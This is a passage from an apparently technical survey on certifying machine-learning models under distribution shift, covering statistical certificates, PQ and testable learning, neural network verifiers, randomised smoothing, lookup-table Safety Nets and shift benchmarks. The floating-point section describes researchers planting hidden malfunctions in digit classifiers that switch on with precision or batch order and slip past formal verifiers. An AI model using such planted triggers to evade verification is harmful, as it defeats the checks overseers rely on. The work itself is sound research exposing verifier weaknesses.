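as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. For a model with 1% error, the certified limit is about 5.7% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1, 14% at 0.2 and 54% at 0.5.

Weber and colleagues derive a more general version, using the fact that a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative determinant. It covers any bounded loss and treats the model as a black box, requiring only the loss's average and variance on a sample from P. With 10,000 test examples, accounting for sampling error with their inequalities raises the 5.7% to about 8.2% at 99% confidence.

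Researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a network called EfficientNet-B7. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and on two collections of text. Earlier certificates required a limit on how sharply the network's output, or its slope, can change, which is hard to calculate for a large network. In a small synthetic test, those certificates loosened as the networks grew deeper or wider, while the new one barely changed. Later fairness certificates build on the same method.

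The bounds held in a test of 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and Yelp reviews, but the certified losses were clearly higher than the actual ones. Part of the gap arises because the certificate covers every shift of a given size, including shifts that change more than class frequencies. In the earlier pneumonia example, the outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 0.1% to 5%, a Hellinger distance of about 0.137. A model with 1% error before the outbreak gets a certified limit of 8.4%. If only the frequency of pneumonia changes, the model's error cannot exceed 5.9%, even if it misses every case.

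In another test the certificate was much tighter. The team coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in training, then swapped the colours for part of the test set. A model that relies on colour alone makes no errors on P and gets every recoloured digit wrong. If 10% of the digits have swapped colours, its error is 10%, exactly what the formula gives. So the certificate still holds for a model that has learned a shortcut, provided the stated radius covers the change that makes the shortcut fail.

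The Hellinger distance suits changes in how often each kind of image appears better than small changes to every image. Suppose, as a simplified model, that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image varies independently with the same spread. If a new camera raises every value by a tenth of that spread, the Hellinger distance is about 0.99. This distance is too large for any certificate on a model with 1% error, though a person might not notice the change.

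### Random changes to the input

The Wasserstein distance handles such changes better. It is the smallest average distance the inputs must move to turn P into Q. Slightly brightening every image is then a small shift, even if no image stays exactly the same.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies accuracy under shifts of this kind by applying a random change to each image, such as a colour adjustment, before passing it to the model. The certificate applies to the model and this random step together.

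The argument starts by pairing each original image with a shifted one. If the two are close, the random step turns them into overlapping ranges of images, and the model's chance of being right can differ between them only as far as the ranges fail to overlap. A function ψ limits this difference in terms of the distance between the two images. The function flattens out as the distance grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. If the Wasserstein distance is at most r, accuracy therefore falls by no more than ψ(r). For random changes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

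ψ(r) = erf(r / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function of statistics. This gives a loss of at most 4 percentage points when r is a tenth of σ, 20 points when it is half of σ, and 38 points when the two are equal. In their colour test, a distance of 1 corresponds to doubling the intensity of one colour, such as red. More randomness makes the certificate decline more slowly, but it also makes the images harder to classify in the first place.

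Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 network, using shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. In one version, the random step kept a single colour channel, chosen at random. The certified accuracy was then 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, which still allows the model to be wrong on about one image in eight. The guarantee is this strong because the procedure discards the information that the shift would alter: rescaling a single channel to a fixed maximum cancels any change in its intensity.

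The method also requires that a shifted image keep its label and that someone can define the distance in advance. A formula can describe colour balance, but Kumar and colleagues leave harder cases, including weather patterns and facial expressions, for future work.

### Who sets the radius

Each of these certificates states that if Q is within a given distance of P, the error is at most a given value. The mathematics proves that the bound follows from the condition, but the developer has to justify the condition itself. In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) aim to make every quantity in a bound observable in data or computable from the model, but their radius, the maximum distance allowed between P and Q, is either a design choice or an estimate from samples. They too assume that the labels have not changed, because unlabelled data cannot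 confirm this.

Even under that assumption, the radius is difficult to estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues write that total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. Weber and colleagues write that their certificate could in principle use unlabelled inputs from Q, but that estimating the Hellinger distance for realistic data remains largely an open problem.

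Without the assumption, the developer needs labelled examples from Q, and then a direct test, which needs no radius, is usually simpler. By the formula in the previous section, if the model classifies about 300 labelled cases from the new hospital and gets them all right, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below 1%.

Past shifts offer some evidence of how large the next one will be. Suppose a developer measures the distance from the training data to each of ten other hospitals and takes the largest as the radius. If the next hospital is like a random draw from the same pool, it has a one in eleven chance of falling outside that radius. This probability may not hold for a hospital in another country or one with a new scanner, because such a hospital may not come from that pool.

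A radius is best justified when the shift can be described physically or statistically. Developers can use public health records to bound how common a disease is likely to become. An engineer can measure how far a camera's colour balance drifts with temperature and age, and the operational design domain can exclude cameras outside that range. Such evidence bounds only one kind of change, so the developer still has to argue that nothing else will change with it.

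Some developers may prefer to start from a tolerable error rate and report the largest shift that a model can withstand. If the application can tolerate 5% error, a model with 1% error can withstand a total variation distance of 0.04 or a Hellinger distance of about 0.089. These figures are useful for comparing models, but it is hard to tell whether they are large or small. For example, a rise in pneumonia from 0.1% to about 2.4% of patients would alone be enough to reach the Hellinger limit.

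For the failure rates required in aviation, the radius would have to be almost zero. A model that never fails on P could fail one time in a billion on Q even if the total variation distance between P and Q were only one in a billion. Showing that two distributions are that close would be at least as hard as testing for the failures themselves.

### Learners that may refuse

The impossibility argument applies only if the predictor must answer for every input. If it may abstain on images from the new scanner, it no longer has to be wrong under one of the two labellings. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a guarantee called PQ learning.

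The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, the following must hold, whatever P and Q are:

share of P outside S + share of Q inside S that h gets wrong ≤ ε

The limit on refusals applies to P because no such limit is possible in general under Q. If Q consists entirely of unfamiliar images, refusing all of them may be the only safe response.

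The Rejectron algorithm first trains h on the labelled data. It then searches the family of models for a rival that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the inputs from Q. The algorithm abstains on the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from Q. This takes at most 1/ε rounds.

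The procedure works because the true labelling is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with h on the training data, so if h were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the search would have found a rival. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs from P.

This assumes that the correct labels are the same in training and in use, that the true labelling belongs to the chosen family, and that the algorithm can find the model with the fewest errors on any set of examples. Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee the last of these.

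The guarantee needs more data than learning without a shift. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, and a family of VC dimension d, the error on Q is at most 2ε and the refusal rate on P at most ε, where

ε = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For a simple family with d equal to 10, a million examples of each kind give an ε of 3.4%, which limits the errors to 6.8%. With d equal to 7 million, even a billion examples leave ε above 1. A better algorithm could not improve much on this in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families the total must be at least of order √(d/n), whereas without a shift it falls in proportion to d/n. Label noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best model in the family has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee a total below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

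The refusal rate under Q can exceed the rate under P by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, so the certificate limits wrong answers but does not ensure that the system is useful. The researchers trained a simple version of the method on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it refused were capitals. The researchers advise against the approach where refusals would fall mostly on one group of people, and recommend collecting more varied data instead. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron into a practical test for harmful shifts.

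Testable learning with distribution shift takes a coarser approach, accepting or rejecting Q as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require the learner to meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε on Q. If the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. They assume nothing about how the inputs in use may differ from the training inputs.

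The number of samples needed to decide whether two distributions are close can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Klivans and colleagues avoid this by checking only the features that matter to the model. Their main method compares the moments (averages of products of up to k variables) of the two sets of inputs. If the moments differ, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign.

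This is sound for families in which each true labelling has one polynomial of degree k just above it and another just below. The squared gap between the two polynomials is a polynomial too, so when the moments of P and Q match, a gap that is small on P is also small on Q.

These results assume that the training inputs follow a known and simple distribution, such as a Gaussian or a sequence of random bits. The running times below are for m input variables.

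| Rule to learn | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule through the origin, noisy labels | Gaussian and similar | polynomial in m/ε |
| Any linear rule, perfect labels | Gaussian | m to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any linear rule, noisy labels | Gaussian or random bits | m to a power of order 1/ε², up to logarithms |
| Decision tree of size s, noisy labels | random bits | m to a power of order log(s/ε) |

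For 10% error, 1/ε² is 100, so a problem with ten variables and noisy labels would take 10^100 steps, ignoring constants. For some other families, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in m, although ordinary learning is much faster.

When the labels are noisy, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. The same λ appears in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid depending on it. A learner may therefore accept Q after it passes every test and still have a high error on it, if the labels changed while the inputs did not.

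The original learners could reject the test distribution Q over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the first learners that must accept Q when its total variation distance from the training distribution is small. In one theorem of *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), however, tolerating a shift of size θ adds 4√θ to the error bound, so tolerating a 1% shift adds 40 percentage points.

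*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and numerical predictions. The number of samples required by its polynomial approximation algorithm grows as a power of the number of variables, and that power rises with the degree of the polynomial required. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) applies better enclosing polynomials to labellings that depend on only a few directions in the input.

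It may be possible to improve on the slow running time for linear rules with noisy labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) notes that the known lower bounds for ordinary learning with noisy labels do not carry over directly to this setting. It proposes a different error standard based on multiaccuracy, which requires a model's errors to be almost uncorrelated with every function in a chosen collection.

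Dropping the assumption about the training distribution looks much harder. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) links testable learning to PQ learning. It follows that testable learning of linear rules on arbitrary training inputs is at least as hard as learning regions with on the order of 1/ε flat sides. When the paper appeared in May 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time method even for regions with two. The paper does give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear rules if the learner may choose inputs and ask for their correct labels. In radiology, that could mean asking a doctor to label images the algorithm has composed, some of which may resemble no real patient.

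## Formal proof and exhaustive checking of neural networks

The bounds so far treat a model as a black box or as one member of a large family. But a trained network is also a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. A program called a verifier can analyze those steps directly and prove a statement about every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested.

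The verifier takes in a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output must have throughout that region. In the most common case, the region is a small neighbourhood of one known input x*,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

and the property is that the network assigns every x in it the same class as x*. The verifier then reports that the property holds, gives a counterexample, or answers "unknown", often because it ran out of time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. A program that hunts for counterexamples and answers "proved" when it finds none is complete but not sound. One that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless.

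A network can be robust around x* and still misclassify x*, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Certified accuracy provides a certificate for a narrow kind of distribution shift. If every input in deployment is an input from P moved by at most ε, with its label unchanged, then R_Q is at most 1 minus the certified accuracy on P.

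### Solving and bounding

Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the sign of z is known for every unit, the network reduces to a linear function and is easy to check. Verification is hard because there are so many possible combinations of signs, up to 2^300 (about 10^90) for a network with 300 units. The general problem is NP-complete.

According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017) was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks. It extends the simplex method for linear problems by letting some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

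Katz and colleagues tried formal proof on 45 early networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units, and the team had ten properties to check. One property limits the score a network may give to "clear of conflict" when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

Newer verifiers avoid most of the case-splitting by calculating bounds. A small network shows how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

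h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The crudest method tracks each quantity's range separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ are at most 2, and y is at most 4, which is correct but too loose a bound.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the quantities depend on the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

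y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which the first method could not exploit. The bound is tighter, but still above 2.5.

Branch and bound finishes the proof by splitting the inputs into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and y is at most 2. If the sum is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the line for h₂ still allows y to reach 3 at the corner where both inputs are 1. The verifier therefore splits this case again by the sign of x₁ − x₂. Then y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2. These three cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, which proves the property.

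The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors for many cases at once. A ReLU also needs a line below it, which can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α part searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound, and the β part adds the conditions from each split to the bound calculation.

### How large a network can be checked

Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, up from 16 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

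Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The overall share hides large differences between problem sets. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on six of them:

| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
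| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign set. The 94% figure does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a new product, because the designers of several problem sets removed the easiest problems and the contestants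 voted on which sets to include.

Verifiers also give wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from α,β-CROWN. Such errors are hard to catch unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof there. Ten of ACT's answers on other problems were marked wrong.

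Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with current methods. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a separately trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds allowed for each image, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided.

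The first network yields a weak certificate. After allowing for sampling error, it limits the error rate to about 35% under any shift that changes each colour value by at most 2 levels.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing handles larger networks by giving up exact reasoning about them. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this combination of network and vote, called the smoothed classifier.

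Cohen and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p_a and the runner-up has probability p_b. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image of length at most

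(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p_b cannot exceed 1 − p_a, writing p for p_a gives a simpler one-sided radius:

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If p is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible network for a given p, one whose boundary between classes is a flat plane. If the plane is at distance t from the image, a noisy copy of the image falls on the correct side with probability Φ(t/σ). Setting this probability equal to p gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). If the image moves less than t towards the plane, it stays on the correct side, and so do more than half of its noisy copies.

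The developer has to estimate p from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network never changes its answer, the largest radius that this many samples can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Certifying a single image this way takes 100,000 runs of the network, and the result still has a small chance of being wrong.

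Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so researchers often clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its classifiers this way. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this cleaning causes a covariate shift that can lower the certification method's performance, because the diffusion model misjudges the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier learned from. The team searched for the noise that made the shift worst and trained the classifier on the resulting images, which gave the best certified accuracy to date on three standard image datasets.

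Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by designing the network so that its output cannot change faster than its input. If a two-class network's score for an image is f(x), and a change of length r in the image can alter the score by at most K·r, then no change shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the answer. Multiplying the corresponding limits for each layer gives a valid K, but for an ordinary network this K is usually far too large to be useful.

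LipNeXt keeps K small by using layers that preserve distances exactly. Most of these layers are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, a distance-preserving filter on a single channel can only shift it and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, compared with at most 32 million for most earlier networks of this type, and it improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

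### Fog, scanners and road layouts

These radii are small compared with the changes a deployed system encounters. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values. With each scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. Light fog that alters every value by 0.1 has a length of about 39, more than 30 times the certified radius.

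A new scanner may similarly change every pixel a little, and a new road layout changes the content of the scene. After such a shift, there may be no known image x* near the new one, so a proof about neighbourhoods of known images does not apply. Increasing ε would not help much, because a region large enough to contain heavy fog would also contain images of other objects, for which the same answer would be wrong.

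One of the competition's traffic-sign networks classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, but 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only sign types that match German ones. The verification problems for these networks concern small changes to individual German images, so solving all of them would not have predicted the accuracy on Belgian or Chinese signs.

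Some researchers have therefore tried to verify how networks behave under meaningful changes to their inputs. The certificates for colour shifts by Kumar and colleagues rely on a formula for the change. Where no formula exists, a second network can produce the change instead. In one set of competition problems, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers describing the desired slant, and produces the slanted image. The verifier treats this network and the classifier as a single network and checks a whole range of slants. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 properties and finding counterexamples to the other eight.

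The same approach can simplify a much harder task in the competition, verifying a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A generative network produces each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier has to cover four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

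Such a proof covers only images that the generative network can produce. If the network has never learned to generate images of wet tarmac, the proof does not cover rainy conditions. To extend the guarantee to real images, the developer has to show that the generator covers them, which is difficult because it involves estimating how far Q lies from P.

A physical model of the change is more trustworthy, but the certified range may be tiny. The MetaRoom problems use a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera sees as it moves. For movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples to six. The verifier lets each pixel vary separately between its lowest and highest value during the movement, so some counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce.

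Another set of problems starts with sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generates misspelled and reworded versions with the same meaning. A separate model turns each version into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box containing all the versions. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples in 662. A point in the box may not correspond to any actual sentence, and a new rewording may lie outside the box.

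### Checking every point of a grid

Collision avoidance allows a much stronger guarantee because the correct answers already exist in tables. For ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system in today's airliners, engineers calculated these tables from a mathematical model of how two aircraft move. The table for drones still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180, and a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks can compress the table, but they introduce errors.

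A Safety Net combines a network with a small lookup table that corrects its errors. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built two for simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal system tells the pilot whether to turn, and the vertical one whether to climb or descend. The team chose a finite number of values for each input, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. They then ran the networks on every combination, compared each answer with the original table, and stored the correct answer wherever the two differed.

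In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, the system uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
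| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers compared three types of unit, two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and two ways of encoding the answer, training each combination five times. They chose ReLU networks with 100 units per layer, using three layers for the horizontal system and five for the vertical one. Training took 77 and 269 hours, respectively. On an ordinary processor, a decision takes 20 to 46 millionths of a second, while ACAS X needs one each second.

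The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which include every case the system can meet after rounding. The aim is to memorise these cases, so testing on the training data is not the serious error it would normally be.

Without the lookup table, the vertical networks would be wrong at about one grid point in 45. With it, they make no errors relative to the original table at any grid point, so the error rate is zero for every distribution over the grid. In the notation of the first section, U contains all such distributions, ε is zero and no confidence level is needed. The guarantee still holds if traffic changes and close encounters become far more common. Christensen and colleagues map the result to the European regulator's objectives for learned systems.

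The guarantee is exact only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings for a full circle, about 9 degrees apart on average, and the system rounds inputs that fall between grid points. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice for those inputs. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that used verifiers to prove agreement with the table over continuous boxes of inputs. Its networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, but the proof fixed both aircraft's speeds and covered only one value of the time until their closest approach.

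The systems are also much simpler than the real ones. Both aircraft in the horizontal system always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full drone system would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 here.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look because Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a full table that needs at least 4 GiB. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the simplified horizontal system and 35 MiB for the simplified vertical one, less than the corresponding Safety Nets. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Compression would matter more at full scale, where even one byte per point would exceed the memory of that flight computer, but they have not built a system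 of that size.

The method cannot transfer to most uses of machine learning, because it needs a complete specification beforehand. Nobody has a table with the correct diagnosis for every possible X-ray. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-10 images, too many to list. Matching the table also doesn't guarantee correct advice. If pilots of other aircraft behave differently from the model used to build the table, the Safety Net will reproduce the table's wrong advice.

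### Floating-point arithmetic

A proof can also fail because it describes a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer of 1. The result can also change with the order of additions, which can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs are processed together.

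Szász and colleagues exploited this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They added units that calculate sums like the one above and switch on a hidden malfunction depending on the result. One version got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another got 0.11% right when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor and with the same software.

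Szász and colleagues then gave five such networks to eight verifiers, in ten configurations. Every configuration detected the simplest malfunction that depended on the order of additions, but missed the hardest of that kind and the one that depended on precision. None of the tested computers triggered the hardest order-dependent malfunction. They conclude that no verifier they know of is sound for networks as deployed. A verifier's proof may be correct for the network as defined mathematically while the running program behaves differently.

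They planted these malfunctions deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary rounding breaks a proof by accident. The problem matters most when a developer buys a network from someone else, or when an input lies very close to the boundary of a proved region. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already reported false proofs from two verifiers. Small discrepancies also arise without an attacker. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the output of SoftSign, a common activation function, should never fall as its input rises, but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

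The 2026 competition changed its rules because of such discrepancies. A counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculate the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof.

The most practical remedy is to fix the precision and the order of operations on the deployed computer and verify that exact calculation. Safety Nets make this fairly easy. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured, rechecking all 36.5 million points of the vertical system would take about half an hour. Engineers could also run the check on the flight computer itself, though more slowly. Verifiers for continuous regions would need a model of the hardware, and Szász and colleagues expect this to require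 a prohibitive amount of computation unless the computer behaves predictably.

### The dispute over world models

These proofs cover only the network's output, but the safety of a car or drone also depends on what that output causes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proofs to an AI system's effects on its surroundings. This approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

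Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected that such proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. A model of how a new molecule affects the human body would need far more detail than anyone can measure, and a proof based on a cruder model might miss the harm it was meant to rule out. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete, allowing for a range of possible behaviour, and that the system can fall back to a safe state if observations contradict the model. That reply is more convincing for a drone in a fenced area than for a system that gives medical advice to millions of people.

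Control engineers already produce small proofs of this kind. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a simulated quadrotor, a four-propeller drone, moving in a vertical plane. The verifier has to show that a learned controller always returns the drone to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. Two tools settled all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Another set covers simple control tasks with two to six variables and requires safety over the entire range of states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, half with proofs.

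A busy street would need far more than six variables. Even in the quadrotor problems, the world model is a small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of flight so that verifiers can handle it more easily. The proof would apply to a real drone only if someone could bound the difference between that network and the drone's actual motion, including in winds absent from the training data.

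## Benchmark experiments on shifted data

The proofs in the last section cover changes that can be specified in advance. For other changes, researchers can collect shifted data and test models on it. A shift benchmark contains labelled examples from two distributions, P and Q. Researchers train a model on data from P, test it on held-out data from both, and compare the scores. Because the examples from Q have labels, the score on them directly estimates the model's performance on Q, but not on other shifted distributions.

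### New photographs and damaged ones

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet, whose original test images had been in use for almost a decade. They tried to avoid any shift by following the original procedure. They took candidates from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and paid online workers to select the images that showed each class. Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower, although the shift was one of the mildest. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

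With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had tuned their models on the old test images for years, but overfitting to those images should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones. The leading explanation was that the old and new test sets came from different distributions, despite the team's efforts to match them.

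Accuracy depended heavily on how the team chose images. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they matched these shares to those of the original images, and by 3.2 points when they took only images that at least 70% of workers had selected. It rose by 2.1 points when they took the most frequently selected images. All of these images came from the same pool and had correct labels.

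Some of the original drop was a statistical artefact. With only about ten workers per image, the measured shares were noisy, and matching on them can let in harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this. Only about 3.6 points of their initial 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies formula-based corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to existing test images at several strengths. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but success on one kind of corruption may not carry over to another. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tried to detect a network's errors by checking whether its answer stayed the same under six mild changes to the image. On images corrupted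 with noise, this worked better than a measure of the network's own confidence, but the advantage disappeared on families of shift that the detector had not been trained on.

### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as those between cameras, countries, years or hospitals. Each example belongs to a domain d, for instance one hospital, with its own distribution P_d. Training and deployment data are different mixtures of these domains:

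P = Σ p_d · P_d and Q = Σ q_d · P_d

If q_d is positive for a hospital where p_d is zero, the model has to work somewhere it has never seen.

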